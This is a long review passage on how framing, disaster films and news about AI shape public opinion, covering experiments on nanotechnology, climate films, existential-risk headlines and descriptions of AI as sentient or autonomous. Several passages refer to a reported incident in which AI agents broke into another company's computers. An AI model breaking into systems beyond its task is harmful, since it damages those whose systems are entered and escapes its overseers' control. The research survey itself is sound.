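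The comparison between 1966 and 1979 is suggestive, but frames were not the only difference. By 1979 there was also an organised movement against nuclear power, and officials were publicly discussing evacuation.

Gamson and Modigliani treat media coverage and public opinion as parallel systems in which people work out what nuclear power means. They used the history of the coverage to interpret opinion polls because they thought one learns little from a bare "for" or "against" without knowing which arguments people had heard. Their method therefore cannot measure how far a frame moved opinion, which would require researchers to control who sees what.

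### When balanced facts divide people

Many scientists in the 2000s expected people to accept nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of molecules, as they learned more about it. Polls seemed to support this expectation, because the few people who said they knew about the subject were the most likely to think its benefits outweighed its risks.

*Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2009) tested this expectation in an experiment with 1,862 people. About 80% had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, yet 90% already had an opinion on whether its risks outweighed its benefits. Some then read balanced information about the risks and benefits, while others read none.

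The information increased disagreement between people with different values. Those with individualistic and hierarchical values, who tend to admire business and accept differences in rank, became more likely to see benefits. Those with egalitarian and communitarian values, who care more about equality and collective welfare, became more likely to see risks. Kahan calls this cultural cognition, the tendency to form beliefs about a risk that fit one's values.

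The experiment also undermined the usual reading of the polls. *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology*, a summary by Yale's Cultural Cognition Project, which ran the study, reports that people with pro-technology values were much more likely to be familiar with nanotechnology. Their values could explain both their knowledge and their support, so teaching everyone else about nanotechnology would not necessarily make them support it.

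*Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* (Kahan and Rejeski, 2009) describes two further experiments by the same group. In one, people read arguments from fictional experts and tended to side with the expert whose values seemed closest to their own, whatever position that expert took. Opinion was less divided when people saw experts who shared their values on both sides of the debate.

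The other experiment varied which use of nanotechnology people thought about while they read the same balanced information. A focus on consumer goods made individualists see more benefits and made egalitarians and communitarians see more risks. A focus on monitoring pollution reversed the pattern. A description of companies earning money by cleaning up the environment did not bring the groups together, although the researchers had hoped it would please everyone.

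The most surprising result was that reassuring messages about using nanotechnology against other dangers, such as arsenic in groundwater or attacks with biological weapons, made nanotechnology itself seem riskier. Kahan and his colleagues think that anxiety about those dangers spilled over to nanotechnology. An AI company that advertises its product as a defence against dangerous AI might have the same problem, although that is a guess from one experiment on another technology. Kahan and Rejeski warn that their laboratory studies, which used invented experts, do not translate directly into advice.

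### Frames compared with facts

In *Framing, Motivated Reasoning, and Opinions About Emergent Technologies* (2011), James Druckman and Toby Bolsen tested whether adding evidence makes an argument more persuasive, using experiments on genetically modified food and carbon nanotubes. Nanotubes are tiny cylinders of carbon with possible uses in energy. The favourable frame for them stressed cheaper and more plentiful energy, and the unfavourable one stressed unknown effects on health. Some participants read a frame alone, and others read it with a supporting research finding.

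Adding the finding made little difference. Factual information also influenced opinions no more than people's values and other background characteristics did. Once people had formed a clear opinion, they interpreted new facts in ways that favoured it, which psychologists call motivated reasoning.

Facts can still matter if people are first warned to expect attempts to undermine them. Bolsen and Druckman (2015), in *Counteracting the Politicization of Science*, studied messages that use the normal uncertainty of science to cast doubt on a scientific consensus. In survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, they warned some participants to expect such messages about nanotubes or hydraulic fracturing, a method of extracting oil and gas. The warning weakened the messages and made information about the consensus more influential. It worked because there was a consensus to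 report, and there is none on whether machines could be conscious.

### A disaster film and its audience

In *The Day After Tomorrow*, released in May 2004, global warming shuts down an ocean current and brings on a new ice age almost at once. The film closely parallels films about self-aware machines because it exaggerates a danger that scientists take seriously.

In *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow*, Leiserowitz (2004) surveyed the American public before and after the film's release and deliberately included extra viewers in the second survey. Of those who had seen the film, 83% were concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of non-viewers, according to The State of SIE, a website about entertainment with social aims. A standard formula converts this gap to a Cohen's d of about 0.35, which is between a small and a medium effect.

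Some of that gap probably existed before anyone saw the film, since people who worry about the climate may be more likely to choose a film about it. The film also received heavy media coverage before it opened, so many people in the comparison group had heard about it without seeing it.

Even if the film caused the whole gap, its effect on national opinion would have been slight. If one adult in ten saw it and it made each viewer 11 percentage points more likely to be concerned, concern in the whole population would rise by 1.1 points, which an ordinary poll could not detect. Leiserowitz found a clear difference between viewers and non-viewers but no general shift in national opinion.

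Polls over a longer period cannot settle the matter either. Gallup found that 28% of Americans worried a great deal about global warming in March 2003, 36% in March 2006 and 41% in March 2007. The film came out between the first two of these polls, but so did much other news, including news of Hurricane Katrina in 2005.

People can also become more worried about a risk while believing less in the danger. In Norwich, England, researchers gave 300 cinema-goers a two-part questionnaire at screenings of the film and invited them to discussion groups a month later. People came out more concerned about climate change but less convinced that extreme events were likely, and they had trouble separating the science from the fiction. A film about a murderous computer could likewise leave its audience more uneasy about AI but less willing to believe that anything like this could happen.

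### How large the effects are and how long they last

The meta-analysis *Real, But Limited* (Eran Amsalem and Alon Zoizner, 2022) averaged the results of 138 framing experiments on political subjects, which gives a more reliable estimate than any single experiment. On average, frames had a medium-sized effect on attitudes (a Cohen's d of around 0.5). At a d of exactly 0.5, a randomly chosen person who had read one frame would lean further in its direction than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 64% of the time.

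The effect on behaviour was much smaller than the effect on questionnaire answers. Changing an answer is easy, but writing to a politician or changing a vote takes effort and gives people time to fall back into old habits. This is a serious problem for the view that stories about AI lead to laws, because legislators mostly notice what people do.

Framing also influenced participants' attitudes much less when they met opposing frames. Amsalem and Zoizner conclude that citizens are more competent than some accounts of framing imply. Experiments with a single frame are therefore a poor guide to ordinary life, in which most people hear from more than one side. These experiments may also overstate the effect because participants have to read the text, whereas newspaper readers can skip it, and because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect.

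Most framing experiments measure opinions within minutes, so they are little help in judging how long framing effects last. For *Getting Real* (2011), Sophie Lecheler and Claes de Vreese showed 625 people a framed news story and questioned them again after a day, a week or two weeks. The effects were surprisingly persistent and lasted longest among people with moderate knowledge of politics.

But the researchers did not give those participants an opposing story in the meantime. Dennis Chong and James Druckman, in *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), gave people competing messages either together or separated by days or weeks. Messages that arrived together tended to cancel out. When time passed between them, the effect of the earlier one faded and most people followed the later one, though people who had thought carefully about the first message tended to stay with it.

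An alarming story about AI could therefore have a real effect for two weeks, but very little after people hear the next reassuring one. If a legislature voted during those two weeks, the timing of the effect might matter more than its size. Neither experiment measured the effect of hearing the same kind of story for years. Hermann and colleagues found small, steady effects of television, which suggests that repetition can have some lasting effect, although they were not studying news frames.

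### What should carry over to AI

Opinions about AI are still less settled than opinions about older political disputes, so framing should affect them more. Druckman and Bolsen found some support for this, since people resisted new facts more once they had made up their minds. But in Kahan's experiment, people who knew almost nothing about nanotechnology formed opinions at once and drew on values they already had, so unfamiliarity with a technology does not leave people open to any message. Neither experiment compared a new technology with an old one under the same frames, so researchers have only partly tested whether framing has larger effects on less settled opinions, and they did so on technologies other than AI.

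Competing messages should make the effects smaller. This is the best supported of the expectations, and researchers have tested it directly and repeatedly on political issues. AI has plenty of competing messages, since the hype and doom that Morris describes appear in the same newspapers. But readers don't always see both in the same week, and Chong and Druckman's results imply that the messages cancel out less completely when they are seen apart. Experiments that present AI as a danger can check this by also showing some people a reply.

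Daily use of AI might also weaken the effect of stories. A person who has asked a chatbot for recipes all year has their own evidence about AI, whereas few people had ever seen the inside of a reactor. Sanchis suggests this may be why public trust in AI rose while press coverage became gloomier. Kasperson and colleagues argue that experience can show people that a hazard is manageable, but that living through a dramatic accident makes the hazard easier to imagine and more frightening.

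None of these studies of nuclear power, nanotechnology, genetically modified food or climate change randomly assigned people to use a technology and then showed them a frightening story about it. Surveys that find frequent users of AI to be less afraid cannot show whether use changes how people react to such a story, because people who like technology are more likely to use it, just as people with pro-technology values were more likely to have heard of nanotechnology. A proper test would give a random half of a group free access to a chatbot for several weeks, then have everyone read the same report about a rogue system. Even then, the result might depend on the story. Someone who uses a chatbot for months learns how often it gets a recipe wrong, but almost nothing about whether a swarm of agents could break into another company's computers.

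## Experiments that present AI as a danger

Several research teams have run framing experiments about AI, comparing people who read an alarming text with people who read a cheerful one or nothing. The alarming texts clearly lower people's opinion of AI but raise support for regulation much less. The largest set of experiments found no consistent sign that reading about human extinction makes people care less about the harms AI already causes.

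### Does talk of extinction distract the public?

An existential risk is one that could wipe out humanity or permanently take away its control over its future. In 2023 an editorial in the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday while AI was causing problems in the present. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay disputing the editorial, also quotes a *Washington Post* article in which critics accused people worried about extinction of obsessing over one catastrophe and ignoring others. Some specialists interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* feared that stories about superintelligence draw attention away from more urgent problems.

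If this distraction claim is true of the public, people who have just read about extinction should care less about biased algorithms, misinformation and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested that prediction in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, each of whom could take part only once. The first experiment had 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June.

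Hoes and Gilardi randomly divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. The second read five about AI's present harms, the third read five about its benefits, and the control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style or political slant would not affect the answers.

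Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi call this rating "capability", but came to suspect that it mixed how probable a harm seemed with how serious it seemed. In the second experiment, participants therefore rated separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how big its impact would be if it happened. In the third, they gave all three ratings.

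The table shows how the extinction headlines changed average ratings. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests a few would look convincing by chance. The P values are adjusted for this, and a value below 0.05 conventionally counts as statistically significant.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 |
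| Capability, existential risks | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
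| Impact, immediate risks | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, immediate risks | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made existential risks seem slightly more real. The average rating rose by 0.28 on the five-point scale, as it would if 28 of every 100 readers moved up one step and the rest gave the same answer.

If the distraction claim is right, ratings of immediate risks should fall. Six of the seven rose, but only one rise was statistically significant. The exception was in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction thought present harms would have less impact. That result only just missed significance and deserves more weight than the article's title suggests. The third experiment did not repeat it. A rough calculation from the third experiment's reported P value gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as 0.42 looks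 unlikely there, but a small one remains possible. The two experiments might differ because half of the participants in the second were British, or the earlier result may have been chance.

In the third experiment, people also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, even if they had just read the extinction headlines. They rated the impact of the two kinds of risk about the same, even though existential risks include human extinction. The scores may partly reflect how easily people can picture a harm.

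In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussing long-term risks does not automatically reduce attention to present ones. She was blunter on social media, where she called the existential risks "sci-fi doom". A blog post, *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes*, objects to that label but accepts the finding, and points out that any bias she had would have pushed her away from that finding. The post's title fairly describes most of the table, since worry about one danger of AI seems to go along with worry about others.

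These experiments are good evidence against the claim that a few headlines about extinction make ordinary readers indifferent to present harms. But participants rated each risk separately, so they could worry about all of them at once. Editors, funders and legislators have limited space, money and time, so extinction could crowd out other subjects in their decisions even if no reader became less concerned. Some versions of the distraction claim are about these groups. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, for example, Britain's House of Lords warned that exaggerated fears must not distract policymakers. Hoes and Gilardi did not test journalists, funders or legislators, or the effect of reading such headlines every week for years.

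### Articles about the benefits and risks of AI

A 2025 experiment in the journal *Science Communication* used longer texts and asked directly about support for AI and for regulation. In May 2024, the researchers surveyed 3,165 Americans from a panel that matched the census on age, gender, education, region and race. Everyone read a one-sentence definition of AI, and the control group read nothing more.

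One of the other two groups read a 426-word mock news article about better medical diagnosis, more efficient work, safer streets and lessons tailored to each student. The other read a 405-word article that covered the same subjects pessimistically, warning, for instance, that students might stop learning to write and spend more time with devices than with teachers. The dangers it described were mostly errors, surveillance and impersonal services, so it was closer to ordinary bad news about AI than to a story about a rogue machine.

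Participants answered on scales from 1 to 7. The positive article raised their ratings of AI's effects on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life by 0.40 points, and the negative article lowered them by 0.80. Support for further AI development rose by 0.24 points after the positive article and fell by 0.67 after the negative one. The negative article had at least twice the effect of the positive one on both measures.

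Support for federal regulation changed much less than beliefs did. The negative article raised support by 0.21 points, about a quarter of the change in beliefs, and the positive article did not lower it. Readers of the negative article also agreed more strongly, by 0.31 points, that scientists should understand all the problems AI might cause before releasing more of it, and they became slightly less confident that science solves more problems than it creates.

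The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the article. This is a sensible way to make sure people read it, but the control group had no article and could not be screened the same way, so the groups may no longer have been equally attentive. Each article also combined many arguments, so it is impossible to tell which of them had the effect.

Shorter texts seem to have less effect. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, an earlier American experiment, participants read a single sentence that presented AI either as social progress or as a "Pandora's box" that might end humanity. Support for developing AI was 59% after the hopeful sentence and 55% after the frightening one, compared with 58% among people who read neither. Some participants also saw pictures of menacing AIs from films, which did not influence their opinions. Seeing a still is much weaker exposure than watching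 a whole film, but the result gives reason to doubt that newspapers change readers' minds about AI by illustrating articles with the Terminator.

### Beliefs move further than policy preferences

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, a discussion paper from the IZA Institute of Labor Economics, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) studied a less dramatic danger, AI's electricity use. Their experiment is useful here because 2,142 Americans answered questions about beliefs, policies and purchases, all on scales from −100 to 100.

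The positive text described research suggesting that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by much more if combined with other policies. The negative text warned that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity in a year as Ireland does. Some versions attributed the information to a scientist and others to a news article, but the source made almost no difference. A control group read neither text.

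| What people were asked about | Change after positive text | Change after negative text |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI helps the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies | −4.2 (not significant) | +5.4 |
| Support for subsidies for AI-enabled heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |
| Preference for an AI thermostat over an ordinary one | +11.2 | no clear change |
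| Plans to use chatbots more | no clear change | −9.3 |
| Likelihood of paying for a chatbot subscription | +8.0 | no clear change |

After the negative text, belief in AI's environmental benefits fell more than five times as much as support for regulation rose. The rise is also uncertain. Brodeur and colleagues predicted its direction in advance and so used a one-sided test, which gave a P value of 0.027. A two-sided test would give 0.054, just above the conventional 0.05 threshold. The control group already favoured stricter rules, but its average score of about 42 left plenty of room for an increase.

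Subsidies are the exception to the pattern, since the positive text raised support for them almost as much as it raised optimism. Brodeur and colleagues suggest this is because the text and the subsidy were both about saving energy in buildings. If they are right, a text has most influence on policies that deal with what it describes. A report about AI agents breaking into another company's computers might then increase support for security tests more than for "regulation" in general.

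The results for intended behaviour are mixed. Brodeur and colleagues describe consumer preferences as largely unaffected, but their positive text made people more interested in AI-enabled thermostats, fridges and washing machines. The negative text had no clear effect on interest in any appliance, but it made people expect to use chatbots less. The experiment did not measure what people actually bought or used, and price would matter more in a shop than in a survey.

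### Messages that mobilise and messages that inform

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) looked for the warnings about AI most likely to make people sign a petition or contact a politician. The team came from the Seismic Foundation, which researches how to engage the public on AI risk; Blue State, a campaign agency; and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They want governments to guard against the dangers of AI, including human extinction, and believed that years of prominent warnings about extinction had failed to create a public movement.

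The experiment tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from rating every message highly.

Messages about jobs came first, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, those about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk came last. *From catastrophic to concrete*, the think tank Centre for Future Generations' summary of the work, ranks existential risk as the weakest theme in every demographic group, but the full paper places it fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

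The ranking fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people worry more about immediate harms. But a ranking only compares messages with one another, so the lowest-ranked message might still persuade people who would otherwise have heard nothing. Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about a theme. One unpopular sentence about a chatbot therapist lowered the average for mental health, and different sentences about extinction might have scored better.

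Trippenbach and colleagues did not check whether anyone went on to sign a petition or contact a politician. The winning theme, jobs, may not prompt political action. People in their focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own job with political action, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations for why the extinction theme did poorly, such as people's wish to avoid thinking about death, are untested for AI.

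A message can move people to act without bringing their beliefs closer to the evidence. Trippenbach and colleagues measured only how compelling people found each message. They discuss news reports of teenagers who killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. They explain that vivid cases like these lead people to think such deaths are more common than they may be, and they consider the stories useful for raising the political importance of AI however common the deaths are. A campaign that followed this advice could gain signatures but leave its audience with a less accurate idea of the risk.

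### Tests with real incidents and doomsday articles in 2026

After the Hugging Face break-in, message testers had a real case to use. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women, held in late July and mid-August. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message.

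In the first round, the script argued that catastrophic risks were plausible because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of the break-in. Many participants were horrified, and Engagious reports that a danger they had dismissed as scaremongering now seemed real to them.

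This is the most direct evidence about a true rogue-AI story, but it is weak. Engagious does not report how many people took part, and there was no control group. The second script also differed in other ways. For example, it admitted that the risks sounded like science fiction, which may be why participants started to mention *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Terminator*. The news about AI had also changed between the rounds.

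The firm also found that participants in the first round supported six proposed measures, including government safety tests and compulsory incident reporting, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If the same is true of the wider public, a frightening story could make people much more afraid without much changing their support for these measures, because they already favour them. Conservatives also preferred specific measures to "more regulation", so the wording of a survey question could hide or exaggerate a story's effect.

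In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), a team of computer scientists and linguists, gave 100 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of published articles about catastrophic risk. They compared the answers that the 97 who passed a reading test gave before and after reading it. The evidence that readers came to see AI's effect on society as worse was overwhelming, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000, which means the data fit a change about 147,000 times better than no change. Like statistical significance, a Bayes factor doesn't measure the size of the change.

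Readers also lost confidence in safety testing (Bayes factor about 37). This result is less secure because the two surveys asked different questions about testing and everyone answered them in the same order, so the later questions may have received lower scores because of their position. The packet's effect on fear of losing control to AI was unclear, and the evidence favoured no change in overall views about AI replacing human work. A text about catastrophe can evidently make people's general view of AI more negative without changing every specific belief.

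*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) studied a live audience at Harvard University. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk based on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed surveys before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies continued largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

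Most of the audience members (54 of 89) did not change their estimate. Those who knew little about the subject changed theirs most, with nine of 15 raising it and none lowering it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. Agreement that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose only from 93% to 96%, since almost everyone agreed before the talk. The study had no comparison group, the speaker, Soares, helped to write it, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title.

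*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) also used real incidents to write scenarios for a survey of 960 Americans. The survey was designed to find out which failures and risks people notice, so it does not measure how reading about an incident changes their opinions. A stronger test than any of these would give a random half of a large sample an accurate account of the Hugging Face break-in and then ask everyone about specific laws.

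### What one reading can and cannot show

Single-exposure experiments with random assignment are good at isolating the immediate effect of a text. Researchers can also change one detail at a time, as Brodeur and colleagues did with the scientist and the journalist.

But participants may guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. Outside an experiment, many people never come across a given story. Most people in Engagious's focus groups had not heard of the Hugging Face break-in, although it had been international news for weeks.

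Another gap is that Hoes and Gilardi, Brodeur and colleagues, and the *Science Communication* team gave each participant only one side of the argument, although competing messages usually shrink framing effects. Engagious did test an optimistic script, and participants disbelieved many of its promises about health, food and the economy. But the firm was looking for a persuasive case for safety rules, and the AI industry's advertisers might have written a more convincing optimistic script.

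Small effects are hard to detect even in large samples. Brodeur and colleagues calculated that they needed 394 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a Cohen's d of 0.2. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so detecting an effect a tenth as large takes a hundred times as many people. The imaginary film raised support for regulation by 0.045 standard deviations through its influence on beliefs and fears, and detecting that effect would take almost 7,800 people in each group. An experiment of ordinary size that finds no effect on policy views therefore cannot rule out a shift that small, though such a shift would rarely matter unless the public was almost evenly divided on the question.

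## Experiments that describe AI as sentient or autonomous

Stories about aware machines often make them both sentient and autonomous. A computer in a film might decide for itself what to do and also fear being switched off. Experiments that separate the two qualities have found that describing AI as autonomous makes it seem slightly more dangerous. Describing it as sentient doesn't reliably do so, though it makes people much more likely to see a mind in it. Both descriptions make people somewhat more concerned about how AI is treated, but neither has consistently raised support for banning advanced AI.

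### An assistant called Corion

The main evidence comes from *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, in which Janet Pauketat of the Sentience Institute and three colleagues ran four vignette experiments with 2,702 American adults.

They first ran three pilot studies with 374 people, partly to learn what the two words mean to the public. For autonomy, people mentioned independence, freedom, decision-making and control. For sentience, they mentioned feeling, but also thinking, awareness and consciousness. The capacities that a second group ranked as part of sentience included self-awareness, free will and human-like intelligence. So a journalist who writes "sentient" can't assume readers will take it to mean only the capacity to feel.

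In the main experiments, everyone read about Corion, a fictional office assistant that does calculations, solves problems and finds and summarises information. Participants read matched lists of seven statements about it, each followed by a short story about a cool breeze. Some of the contrasts were:

| Quality | Corion without it | Corion with it |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Can never turn itself on. When the breeze cooled the room, it stayed off until someone needed a calculation. | Can turn itself on at any time. It switched itself on when the breeze came, gave up its maths and chose to read about wind and heat. |
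| Sentience | Has no senses, moods or emotions. It did not feel the breeze. | Has unlimited senses and a wide range of emotions. It took intense pleasure in the breeze and was happy for the rest of the day. |

Everyone then read the same account of a bad day at work, in which the boss blamed Corion for a mistake and made it work overtime after its colleagues had stopped.

Participants answered seven sets of questions. In three, they rated Corion from 0 to 100 on how autonomous it was, how sentient it was and how much of a mind it had. The other four were about robots and AI in general and used scales from 1 to 7. Two of these measured moral concern, such as whether AIs deserve respect, and one measured perceived harm, such as whether AI may harm future generations. The last measured support for bans on advanced AI, including a global ban on developing AI-enhanced humans. A text about one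 assistant could change the answers to these four only by changing people's view of AI as a whole.

The first experiment (254 people) varied only autonomy, and the second (256) varied only sentience. The third (741) and fourth (1,451) combined them, so that Corion was autonomous, sentient, both or neither. The researchers labelled the descriptions "autonomy" and "sentience" in the first three experiments, but dropped the labels in the fourth in case they clashed with people's own ideas of what the words mean. They also removed 66 people from the fourth experiment for failing an attention check. Of these, 43 had read that Corion was sentient, but they were too few to change the averages much.

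### Autonomy and perceived harm

The table shows how each description affected the two outcomes most relevant to how stories about AI influence law. The Cohen's d values for the third and fourth experiments are approximate conversions from the reported test statistics.

| Experiment | Corion described as | Perceived harm from AI | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Autonomous | Up (d = 0.28) | No clear change |
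| 2 | Sentient | Up (d = 0.32) | Up (d = 0.30) |
| 3 | Autonomous | Up (d ≈ 0.24) | No clear change |
| 3 | Sentient | No clear change | Down (d ≈ 0.15) |
| 4 | Autonomous | Up (d ≈ 0.11) | No clear change |
| 4 | Sentient | No clear change | No clear change |

Describing AI as autonomous raised perceived harm in every experiment. In the first, it raised ratings by about 0.48 points on the seven-point scale, or about 0.28 standard deviations (SD ≈ 1.7). The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.06 to 0.90 points, so the true effect could have been trivial or nearly a full point.

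The larger experiments found smaller effects. Autonomy accounted for about 1% of the variation in perceived harm in the third experiment and 0.3% in the fourth. Since the fourth had almost six times as many participants as the first, the first experiment's estimate of 0.28 is probably too high.

Corion is an autonomous assistant that wakes up to read about the wind and never hurts anyone, yet its story still made AI seem slightly more dangerous. Research cited by Pauketat and colleagues suggests this may be because people feel more threatened when a non-human thing shares a capacity they consider uniquely human, such as governing oneself, than when it shares one they already attribute to chimpanzees and chickens, such as feeling pain. A story about an autonomous system that breaks into another company's computers might have a larger effect, but part of that effect would be due to the break-in.

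The comparison may also exaggerate the effect a news story would have. Participants who didn't read about the autonomous Corion read about a machine that could do nothing by itself, which some may have found reassuring. No group read a neutral description, so it is unclear how much of the difference was due to alarm about the autonomous Corion.

Describing AI as autonomous never clearly raised support for bans, but the fourth experiment could easily have missed a small effect. In that experiment, people who perceived more harm also favoured bans more, with a correlation of 0.58. Even if this correlation arose entirely because fear makes people want bans, an effect of 0.11 on perceived harm would raise support for bans by only about 0.11 × 0.58 ≈ 0.06 standard deviations. Detecting a change that small would take more than 4,000 people in each group, and the experiment had about 725. Its results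 do make a large effect on bans very unlikely.

The questions about bans also had little connection to the story, since AI-enhanced humans have little in common with an office assistant. If Brodeur and colleagues are right that a text mainly affects views on policies about the thing it describes, a question about machines that can switch themselves on might have produced a different answer. Pauketat and colleagues cite an earlier study in which describing robots as autonomous did increase support for halting robotics research.

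### Sentience and perceived harm

The results for sentience varied across experiments. In the second experiment, reading about a sentient Corion raised perceived harm by about half a point and support for bans by about 0.6 points. In the third, it left perceived harm unchanged and lowered support for bans, and in the fourth, it had no clear effect on either.

Pauketat and colleagues suggest several reasons. The third experiment took place after the release of ChatGPT, when news about AI had changed. The labels may also have confused people who think of autonomy as part of sentience. But the second experiment also used labels, and the earlier rise did not return when the fourth experiment dropped them.

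A better explanation, which they also offer, is that people who read about a sentient machine assume it is autonomous. In the second experiment, the text did not describe Corion's autonomy, and people who read that it had feelings rated its autonomy about 37 points higher out of 100 than people who read that it had no feelings. In the third and fourth experiments, the text said whether Corion was autonomous, and sentience affected the autonomy ratings only about a quarter as much. If autonomy frightens people, a sentient machine should frighten them mainly when they can assume it is also autonomous. An exploratory analysis of the fourth experiment supports this.

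That explanation fits the results on fear but not those on bans, because describing AI as autonomous didn't clearly raise support for bans, even when the text did so explicitly. Support rose in the second experiment (P = 0.016) and fell in the third (P = 0.037), but each experiment tested several outcomes, so neither result is strong enough to rule out chance. Chance is also the simplest explanation for both changes, since the largest experiment found no clear effect.

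The results for moral concern were more consistent. Moral concern was lowest when Corion was neither sentient nor autonomous. Either quality tended to raise it slightly, and adding the other made little further difference.

### Why the pooled effect of 0.90 is not an effect on fear

Pauketat and colleagues also pooled their experiments and found an average d of 0.90 for sentience and 0.70 for autonomy. The 0.90 effect is large, but it is an average across all seven sets of questions, including the three about Corion, so it does not show that stories about sentient machines have a large effect on fear or on demand for new laws.

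In the second experiment, describing Corion as sentient raised ratings of its sentience by 2.91 standard deviations, of its mind by 2.14 and of its autonomy by 1.64. The effects on the four sets of questions about AI in general were much smaller, ranging from 0.24 to 0.32 with an average of 0.28. The average of all seven effects is 1.12, which hides this difference.

The largest of these numbers comes from a check that people had taken in the text, in which readers who were told that Corion had feelings reported that it did. Pauketat and colleagues repeated the pooled analysis without the ratings of autonomy and sentience and got consistent results, but they kept the ratings of Corion's mind, which also changed a great deal. The figure of 0.90 is good evidence that calling a machine sentient makes people attribute a mind to it. Evidence for effects on fear and policy has to come from the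 separate results in the table.

### Would a perfectly human-like machine convince people?

People who read that Corion felt pleasure and irritation rated its sentience at 69 out of 100 on average, but they may have been answering within the story. Someone watching a film can agree that the computer in it is frightened without believing that a real computer could be.

The experiments in *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness* come closer to testing what people really believe. Across one main and four supplementary experiments, 3,455 participants imagined interacting with future AI systems that behaved, looked and functioned exactly like humans. On average, they rated these systems about as conscious as an ant, and far less conscious than a chimpanzee or a person.

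*The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (Caviola, 2025) describes very similar experiments by Caviola and Ladak. The two accounts may come from the same project, so they should not count as independent confirmation, but this one describes the method more fully. Participants imagined being in the year 2200 and having just spent an hour on a video call with Emma, a warm and friendly new colleague. They then learned that Emma was an AI designed to copy human psychology and that experts unanimously agreed she had real feelings. They rated from 0 to 100 how far she had real feelings, desires and other mental states. Seventy per cent of participants rated an ant higher than Emma.

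Other versions removed possible reasons for doubt one at a time:

- Participants imagined working with Emma for a year instead of an hour. Her rating rose slightly but stayed below the ant's.
- Emma was a complete digital copy of a human brain, with everything that makes people sentient. Her rating rose to about the ant's.
- Emma had a robotic body that perfectly resembled a human one, including its skin and hair. She again scored about the same as the ant.
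- Emma had a living human body, with a chip in place of the brain. This did not raise her rating above the ant's either.

Caviola reports that people who learned that experts considered an AI sentient rated it higher than people who heard no expert opinion. The averages differed only slightly, at 8.60 and 13.83 out of 100. He attaches the higher number to the group that heard no expert opinion, which contradicts his own description, so he has probably swapped them. Either way, most people remained unconvinced even when they were told that experts unanimously considered the AI sentient.

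Participants in *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness* also gave higher ratings when they formed an emotional connection with the system or when it had a physical body. Ratings rose most when the story described a human gradually turning into an AI while keeping the same memories and personality, possibly because readers began with someone they knew to be conscious and could not find a moment at which the consciousness disappeared.

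Many people gave the more advanced systems very low ratings and others gave them very high ones, so the averages hide wide disagreement. A film about a conscious machine could therefore leave most of its audience sceptical and still appeal to a minority who find the idea convincing.

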